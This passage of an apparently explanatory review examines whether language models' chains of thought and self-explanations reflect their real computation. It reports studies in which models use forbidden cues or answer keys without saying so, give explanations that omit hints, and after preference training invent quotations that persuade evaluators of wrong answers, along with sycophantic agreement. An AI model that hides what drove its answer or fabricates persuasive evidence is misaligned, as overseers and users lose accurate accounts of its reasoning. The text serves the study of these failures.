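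The text can be accurate even when there is a gap between probe and monitor. Someone who suspects the answer is B may reasonably check the other options before writing B down, and the monitor would find no answer in the text until then. The text is misleading when it describes an open search that isn't happening. The forced answers matter here because they come from the model itself, whereas a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

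Chains of thought also contain moments where the model doubts or revises its answer. Boppana and colleagues say in their abstract that these appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Their counts for R1 on the recall questions show a weaker pattern, with 0.045 such moments per step in ordinary responses and 0.020 in those where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. Doubts followed shifts in the probe's prediction in some tests and preceded them in others. An expression of doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the model changed its answer.

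Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They tested smaller models from three families, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on logic puzzles, the graduate science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, $p_i-p_{i-1}$, where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$. For example, if confidence is 20% before any reasoning and 25%, 30%, 90% and 92% after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Real chains of thought often have one rise much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

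Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning text, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but both could be right because the two studies cover different ranges of difficulty. Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model was right without any reasoning text, and those are the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the answer present from the start.

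*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared nine models on seven benchmarks and found that the internal commitment to an answer and its appearance in the text coincided on 61.9% of steps on average. A reader would therefore often be wrong about whether the model had settled on an answer, though not necessarily about its reasons.

### Deleting and altering the steps

If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove a step from its reasoning text, the step may have been unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which deleting half the reasoning steps barely reduced a model's performance. Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote the study, warned that the reasoning text may not be linked to the final output.

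Deleting a reasoning step to test its effect can underestimate how much the step matters, because the model may redo the missing work when it answers, or another step may contain the same result.

Changing a step avoids some of this, because a wrong number gives the model something false to use. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

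The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the model could still rely on the correct earlier text when the researchers altered the later text, but they removed everything after the earlier text when they altered that. The last figure also means that errors after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues write that the later steps have "little to no influence", which is true when those steps are left out but too strong when they are filled with errors. They acknowledge that the later text may serve other purposes, and that forcing an answer can make a model commit to one when it would otherwise have continued reasoning.

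Even when the answer depends on a reasoning step, that step may not mean what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The person needs these notes to solve the problem, but the notes may leave out most of the work and may be written in a private code.

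Their mathematical example is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a program computes each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but the list doesn't show how it combined them. It could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and deleting or altering those numbers would still make the answer wrong. Experiments that delete or alter a model's written steps can therefore find the steps that matter, which Levy and colleagues say readers fail to identify from the text. But they can't confirm that the model uses those steps in their ordinary English sense.

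### Turning internal states into words

Another method looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the model's internal states. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, estimate which words each internal state makes the model more likely to write. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer, they compute

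$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones, on average over a large collection of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ turns it into a rough last-layer state, which the model's usual output step converts into scores for words.

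Wang and colleagues then compared pairs of chains of thought about the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful in existing benchmarks. At each layer and each stage of the text, they identified the words that best matched the difference between the model's internal states for the two chains. In faithful chains, these words remained closely related to the question and were increasingly about checking. In unfaithful chains, words related to the question faded early and were replaced by words for explaining and reporting. They used a simple classifier to predict whether a new chain is faithful, based on how strongly the model's internal states match the words associated with faithful chains and how that match changes over the text.

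The researchers scored the classifier by averaging its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, so guessing would give 0.5. Over five datasets, it averaged 0.749 for Qwen3, where the best alternative scored 0.655, and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, where the best alternative scored 0.644. A language model that judged Qwen3's chains from the text alone averaged about 0.58. Internal states evidently contain information about faithfulness that a reader of the text would miss.

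An average near 0.75 still leaves many errors, and the classifier depends on the benchmarks' labels being right. Comparing answers to the same question controls for topic but not style, so the classifier may partly be detecting a writing style common in chains labelled unfaithful. It can flag a chain of thought as suspicious but, unlike a traced diagram, it doesn't identify a hidden cause such as the user's hint of 4.

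### Can a model report on its own workings?

The addition case fits Sarkar's (2024) argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its answer isn't derived from the process that produced the answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text. SHAP computes its scores from the model's behaviour, but this second run has no such connection to the first. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it describes. The argument also applies when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

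The argument assumes that the model has no access to information about the earlier process. Levy and colleagues point out that a language model recreates its earlier internal states exactly each time it writes a token. The activations behind "95" are therefore present again while Claude writes its explanation, and its attention layers can draw on them. This makes an accurate report possible in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether models use these activations when they explain themselves.

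Some of these experiments ask models to predict their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, which found that a model trained for this task predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. But a model could predict its answer by first working it out internally, just as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. It could then make a correct prediction without being able to report how it reached the answer.

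A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask the model to report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words. Adding the difference to Claude's activations during another conversation injects the concept of dust without mentioning it. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

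Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, at the layer and strength that worked best. A success counted only if the model reported an injection before writing the injected word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. None of the commercial models Lindsey tested reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and the injections didn't make Claude more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable ones did best, so newer models may be more reliable.

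Singh and colleagues doubt that such successes require a model to monitor its own states, because a model could answer correctly by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When given "manipulated prompt" as a third option, Llama did about as well as guessing, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

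Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can notice a disturbance without identifying its source. But an explanation is supposed to identify the source, and a model that can't tell an instruction in its prompt from a change to its activations is badly placed to report which of them caused its answer.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well, so the model's success didn't require access to its internal states. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of describers.

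Other studies also found that models detect a change more easily than they identify it. In tests with 821 concepts, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open-weight Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection correctly but then guessed the wrong concept, often "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, which detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes the mechanism traced in that model, in which some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This is a causal path from an internal state to a report about it, but it could convey little more than that something is wrong.

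Such reports also depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* found that giving Llama 3.3 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although similar information had helped a Qwen model.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary self-explanation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply in a conversation where it made no sense, and Claude called the word an accident in its next reply. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its own output therefore depended on its earlier internal states, which Sarkar's argument rules out. The claim that the word was intentional was false, because Lindsey had written it, so an explanation can draw on the model's internal states and still mislead readers about where the output came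 from.

How well models report injections also depends on training. The versions of Claude that had only been pretrained did no better than chance on Lindsey's test. Macar and colleagues found the strongest detection when their model answered in the assistant role it had learned after pretraining. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with only 7 billion weights to report injected concepts, including "volcano", which had not been injected during training.

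## Experiments on training with human preferences

In the cosine example, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's false step to the user's hint, but they couldn't trace it to anything in the model's training. Preference training is a plausible cause, because raters reward explanations they like and can't inspect the computation behind them. Researchers have tested this possibility by comparing models before and after training and by changing what the reward model receives. Others have searched preference data for rater preferences that training could pass on to models.

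### Why hiding a shortcut can earn more reward

A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, which doesn't depend on the computation that produced the response. If one model works out a mathematics problem and another copies the answer from a leaked key, they get the same score as long as they write the same solution. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for reward models' tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

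Suppose the prompt forbids using the leaked answer key and raters object to its use. If they didn't object, a model would lose nothing by mentioning the key. In an invented example, a correct solution scores 10 if it doesn't mention the key and 6 if it admits using it, while any wrong solution scores 2. The model gets 50% of the problems right by itself and 90% with the key.

| What the model does | Average score |
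|---|---|
| Solves the problems itself | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0 |
| Uses the key and admits it | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 |
| Uses the key and doesn't mention it | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |

Training therefore pushes this model towards using the key silently. The raters wanted the opposite, and nobody had to intend any deception.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether a real reward model scores responses in this way. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write three responses to each of 200 mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using a forbidden solution, and a correct one that didn't mention using it. The reward model gave high scores to the correct responses that didn't mention the violation and lower scores to those that admitted it. When the researchers removed the prohibition from the prompt, correct responses scored high with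 or without an admission.

The penalty therefore came from the prohibition, so the argument applies only to causes that a prompt prohibits or a rater objects to, such as an applicant's postcode. It gives no reason to expect a model either to hide a harmless cause or to report it accurately.

### Math Book and BiasQA

Ferreira and colleagues then tested whether selecting responses or training a model with such a reward model makes explanations less faithful. They built two tasks, each with a cue and a prompt instructing the model not to use it.

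In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve, but the model is told not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products". The model is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

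To measure how much the model used the cue, the researchers reran every question without it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, answered 74.8% of the Math Book questions correctly with the solution and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned the solution. So the model was already breaking the rule, usually without mentioning the solution, before the experimenters applied any reward. It was an instruction-following model that had already been through its developer's own preference training, so the experiment measures the effect of further preference training.

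The simplest way to apply a reward model is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. This changes nothing inside the language model, so any difference comes from the reward model's choices. The results for 16 responses, with the larger of two reward models, were:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
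| Math Book: explanation admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answer, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answer, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: explanation admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book figures are weak evidence of growing concealment, though Ferreira and colleagues read them that way because accuracy rose while acknowledgment fell. Accuracy rose even more when the solution was missing, since the highest-scoring of 16 attempts is more likely to be right. The accuracy gained from having the solution therefore shrank, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The drop in acknowledgment was about three of the 254 test questions, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

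BiasQA is better evidence. Choosing by reward made stereotyped answers much more common when the profession was given, but barely affected the answers when it was missing. The profession's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations that mentioned using a stereotype rose by only 7 points. A language model classified the explanations, and its labels matched the researchers' on 79% of a BiasQA sample and 95% of a Math Book sample. Its BiasQA errors were mostly false positives, so the true rates may be lower.

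Ferreira and colleagues also trained the language model to favour the best of ten generated responses to each question over the worst, using the reward model to pick both. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer suggested by the cue without mentioning the cue, and gave a different answer when the cue was absent. They measured this for the model's single most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 samples.

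| | Math Book, likeliest response | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, likeliest response | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Trained with the smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Trained with the larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Training with the larger reward model increased unfaithful explanations in every column, though only slightly in the first. The smaller reward model increased them in the majority answers for Math Book and reduced them in those for BiasQA. The two reward models had opposite effects on BiasQA even though they come from the same developer, so findings about one can't be generalized to all preference training. Results for a smaller language model, Llama 3.2 3B, were broadly similar to those for the 8B model.

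### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

If the reward model lacks information about the computation, supplying some should help. Ferreira and colleagues compared the language model's answers to the same question with and without the cue. When the comparison suggested that the cue had changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then penalise hidden violations as well as open ones.

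The researchers tried two rules for adding the sentence. The looser rule added it whenever the two answers differed. The stricter rule also required that the original answer, and not the other, was the one the cue suggested. With the best of 16 responses, the stricter rule closed 41% of the gap between performance with and without the cue in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the looser rule. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from telling the reward model which responses had relied on the cue, rather than from the wording alone.

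The remedy also helped in training. With the larger reward model and the stricter rule, it reduced the rate of unfaithful explanations in the BiasQA majority answers from 25.0% to 11.7%, below the rate before training. In Math Book it reduced the rate only from 33.9% to 32.5%. Across both rules, both reward models and all four measures, the remedy reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons.

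When the researchers selected the best of 16 responses, the remedy did not make admissions more common. Under the stricter rule, the acknowledgment rate was 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA, compared with 1.7% and 30.3% without the remedy. The invented scores show why: once the reward model can detect silent use of the key, that behaviour earns 5.6 instead of 9.2, the same as admitting it, so the best available score is the 6.0 for solving the problems without the key. The explanations become more accurate because the model relies less on the information they omit. This would help a bank that wants a lending model that does not penalise applicants for their postcode, but it would not help a bank find out what its existing model does.

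The method also needs someone to name the cue in advance and remove it cleanly. The bank could do this for postcodes if it already suspected them, but not for an influence nobody had thought of, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Ferreira and colleagues tested the trained models on 300 questions about software, in the Math Book format, and found only small differences.

A reward for faithfulness can fail if it measures the wrong thing. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model when its decisions depended on its written reasoning, which the researchers tested by altering the text. The reward did not make the reasoning more faithful, and a model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Training runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards, which is a reason for caution about small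 differences in any of these experiments.

### Arguments that persuade evaluators of wrong answers

Ferreira and colleagues measured explanations by computer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, brought in people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training. Their argument depends on the difference between three ways of scoring a response:

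- its true correctness, which experts can establish if they have enough time
- the rating that a person gives it under ordinary time pressure
- the score from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model

Developers want language models to be correct, but they train them on scores from a reward model, which learns from human ratings. If confident rhetoric misleads the people who give those ratings, the reward model probably rewards it too. A language model that becomes more rhetorical would then get higher rewards and human ratings without becoming more correct.

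Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a language model based on Llama 2 7B read a story or article, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had too little human data for a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

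For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, who had the full text and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
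|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, although correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators hadn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

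One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained model picked the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The original model also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the evaluators found it less convincing. In the programming task, the trained model's code had fewer separate functions and was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

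Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness and showed evaluators the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed reward. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because this reward did not depend on their quality. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the outputs persuasive.

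The study measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether they formed false beliefs about why the model gave them. An argument that the text supports answer B is a justification, in Miller's sense, and need not describe how the model chose B. An invented quotation comes closest to a misleading explanation, because a reader will assume that the model found the passage in the text and based its choice on it. But Wen and colleagues did not test what caused the answers, so their figures do not measure how often explanations were unfaithful.

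### Missing stories in the reading task

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that the models they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then examined the code and found two problems with the reading task.

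The first was that the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could score only how true the argument sounded. The second was that the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred before giving them to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The language model could therefore seldom learn to be right, but it was still rewarded for arguments that sounded true.

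Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before answering, whereas the original model answered first, and they rewrote the instructions to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

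This is good evidence that the original training wasn't a fair sample of standard practice, but the re-examination doesn't establish exactly what went wrong. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the stories clearly matter for accuracy. However, the pattern that had suggested trickery, a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. Either the new language model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. The researchers lacked the computing time to find out which, since each run took eight large processors about three days.

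The new instructions may also have made the reward model better informed than an ordinary rater. The instructions were to judge whether the answer was correct, and they included an explanation that marks on each quotation would show whether it appeared in the story. Invented quotations, the trained model's most effective trick in the original study, would be far less useful against a reward model with this information.

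The original researchers reply in the online version of the re-examination that they left the story out on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, though the largest developers may be able to avoid it. They still call the result unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

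Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in the earlier studies cited to support this design had other help, such as opposing arguments or a tool for checking quotations. They also complain that the original paper doesn't mention the missing stories. An appendix to that paper does list both models' inputs without the story, but the language model received part of it, so readers could hardly have learned from the list what each model was given.

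Much of the original study is not in dispute. Chandna and colleagues don't contest that the 35 evaluators accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers even though they had the full texts. They ran no human study, and they retrained only one of the three models. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and nobody has measured whether its wrong answers became more convincing. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating these experiments as a measure of how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

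### What the raters reward

The incentive argument also depends on raters preferring something other than an accurate account. Most of the evidence on this concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic's raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or agreed more with the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices with the formula

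$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first response has more of feature $i$, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about that feature when the other features stay the same. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

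Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses with the reward model used for Claude 2, the effects were similarly mixed, with some forms of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing. They made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. Selecting responses with this version gave more truthful results, so the ordinary version had sometimes scored less truthful responses higher because of other qualities.

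Agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judged whether each user's claim was valid before looking at which response people chose. For three collections of human comparisons, they took the share of cases where the preferred response agreed more with the user and subtracted the share where it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for Anthropic's data, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

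The exceptions depend on who rated the replies and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but went against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are users choosing between replies to their own messages. Training on one of these datasets could therefore teach a model a habit that training on the other would discourage.

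Developers also replace human raters with language models that follow written criteria, which can introduce other biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the criteria emphasised the value than when they played it down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

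Sycophancy can increase without further training. In 14 existing models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A developer who found a sycophantic answer in a product would have to rule out the profile as the cause before attributing the answer to training on raters' preferences.

Sycophancy can make an explanation misleading when the user's opinion influences the answer and the explanation omits that influence. A model that answers B because the user believes B, and then defends B with facts about chemistry, does what many models did in the hint tests. Preference data that rewards agreement could strengthen the user's influence on the answer. It might also discourage models from admitting that influence, since few users would be impressed by a reply that cites their own opinion as its reason. Neither Sharma and colleagues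 nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this second effect, because they labelled responses for agreement and not for whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

### How much of the argument the experiments support

A reward model that receives only text must give identical texts the same score, so the first step of the incentive argument needs no experiment. Ferreira and colleagues' scores for 200 problems support the second step, that admitting a forbidden shortcut can lower the reward. As a remedy, they gave the reward model the missing information and changed nothing else about it. Unfaithful explanations usually became rarer, which is the best evidence that this information matters.

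The evidence that preference training makes explanations less faithful is weaker. The effect appeared in small models on tasks built to produce it, and it reversed on BiasQA with one reward model. The models also left forbidden cues out of their explanations from the start. Ferreira and colleagues began with models that had already had some preference training, so their experiments can't show how much of this omission comes from it. Wen and colleagues show that training with a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but their reading task can't show how strong the effect is when the reward model has the information it needs.

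None of these studies compared models that differ only in which reasons the raters preferred, so none tested whether raters' ideas about lenders could have shaped the refused applicant's letter. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this plausible by showing that raters' tastes get into the data, but they don't show that a taste for particular reasons changes a model's explanations without changing its decisions.

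## Experiments on imitating explanations and on rewarding correct answers

Raters can only choose between explanations that a model can already write. Models learn to write them earlier, by imitating text that people wrote. Developers of reasoning models also add a training stage that rewards correct answers regardless of the explanation. Researchers have varied both kinds of training and checked whether the explanations became more accurate.

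### Imitating the reasons people give

Pretraining text contains many explanations written by people, and researchers have collected more. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators saw each pair with its label and explained why the label was correct. For an invented pair, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is sleeping", the label would be "contradiction", and an annotator might write that nobody can sleep and play the guitar at the same time.

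The annotators were justifying an answer they already had, and a model may reach the same label differently. Suppose most sentences containing "sleeping" belong to contradictions. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains that word, without using the first sentence. If it has also learned to write like the annotators, it will explain that nobody can sleep and play the guitar at the same time, and readers will believe that it compared the two sentences.

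Imitating human explanations can't teach a model to describe how it reached its own answer, because a model that compares the sentences and a model that looks for "sleeping" are trained to imitate the same text. Reward models that are given only text can't correct this either, which may be why Claude incorrectly said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. More careful annotators wouldn't help much, because people often misreport their own reasons, and even an accurate report would describe the person's reasoning rather than the model's.

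### Training models on measurements of their own workings

A developer could instead measure what a model computes and train it to write that. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three kinds of question about a target model, Llama 3.1 8B:

- what kind of input activates a given internal feature
- how the output would change if some activations came from a different prompt
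- how the answer would change without a certain part of the prompt

For each question $q$, a measuring procedure $T$ works out the correct reply from the target $M$. A second model, the explainer, then learns to give that reply. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p\bigl(T(M,q)\mid q\bigr)\bigr],$$

which is small when the explainer gives the measured replies a high probability. The reason in e-SNLI is the same for every model that learns from it, but $T(M,q)$ depends on $M$, so a target that works differently gives the explainer a different text to learn.

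The question about missing parts of the prompt is close to a hint test. If a prompt contains "Hint: B", the researchers delete the hint, run the target again and record whether the answer changes and to what. The explainer has to predict both, so training pushes it to report correctly whether the hint influenced the answer.

For the questions about features, the explainers learned from existing descriptions of what activates each feature. In one test, a language model judged how well their descriptions of 1,550 unseen features matched the existing ones. In the other, the explainers described whole activations, which were not part of their training. The score was the correlation between the activity each description predicted and the real activity. Both scores are out of 100.

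| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the target's score on unseen features but added only about 6 points on whole activations. The existing descriptions were also rough, since the activity they predicted correlated with the real activity at only 0.43. An explainer that learns from such descriptions learns their mistakes too, including any labels that fit only one collection of texts, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

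Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because the target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama 70B did. But Llama 3 8B, an older model from the same family, did equally well. The 70B model's score on unseen features had been 63.9 before the researchers taught it to translate the target's activations into its own format. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having similar internals rather than from access that only the model itself has. Even when the target explains itself, the explainer describes the model as it was before the explainer's training, so it is not quite describing itself.

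Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied decisions instead of features. They fine-tuned language models to give attributes particular weights when making choices, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the models had not been fine-tuned to make. The bank in the invented example needs something similar, a letter that accurately reports how much weight the postcode had. To train a model to write such letters, the bank would first have to measure that weight.

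Different measures of faithfulness can also conflict when used as training goals. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models with 4 to 8 billion weights write several chains of thought for each question. They scored the chains with one test of faithfulness, trained the model towards the highest-scoring chain, and then applied the other tests. Four of the tests altered the reasoning text, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training for one of these four improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons.

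A fifth test erased the knowledge behind a written step from the model's weights and checked whether the answer changed. Training for this test improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, which makes it the better training target. But it covers only knowledge that the model wrote down, so a model could do well on it and still leave out a professor's hint. Sun and colleagues didn't include hint tests because the results depend on what counts as admitting that a hint was used.

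### Rewarding correct answers

Outcome-based reinforcement learning seems to avoid the problem of raters who prefer a pleasing explanation, because the explanation does not affect the reward. Chen and colleagues, who ran the hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had another reason to expect it to help. The models they tested seldom needed a chain of thought to answer, and training on hard problems might lead a model to do more of its reasoning in writing and so mention more of what influenced it.

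Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which the model acknowledged the hints it used rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on MMLU, a test of general questions, and by 41% on graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training didn't raise it further. If the 63% and 41% are the gains up to those levels, the rates started at about 17% and 14%, and training added roughly 11 and 6 percentage points. The model still didn't mention most of the hints it used.

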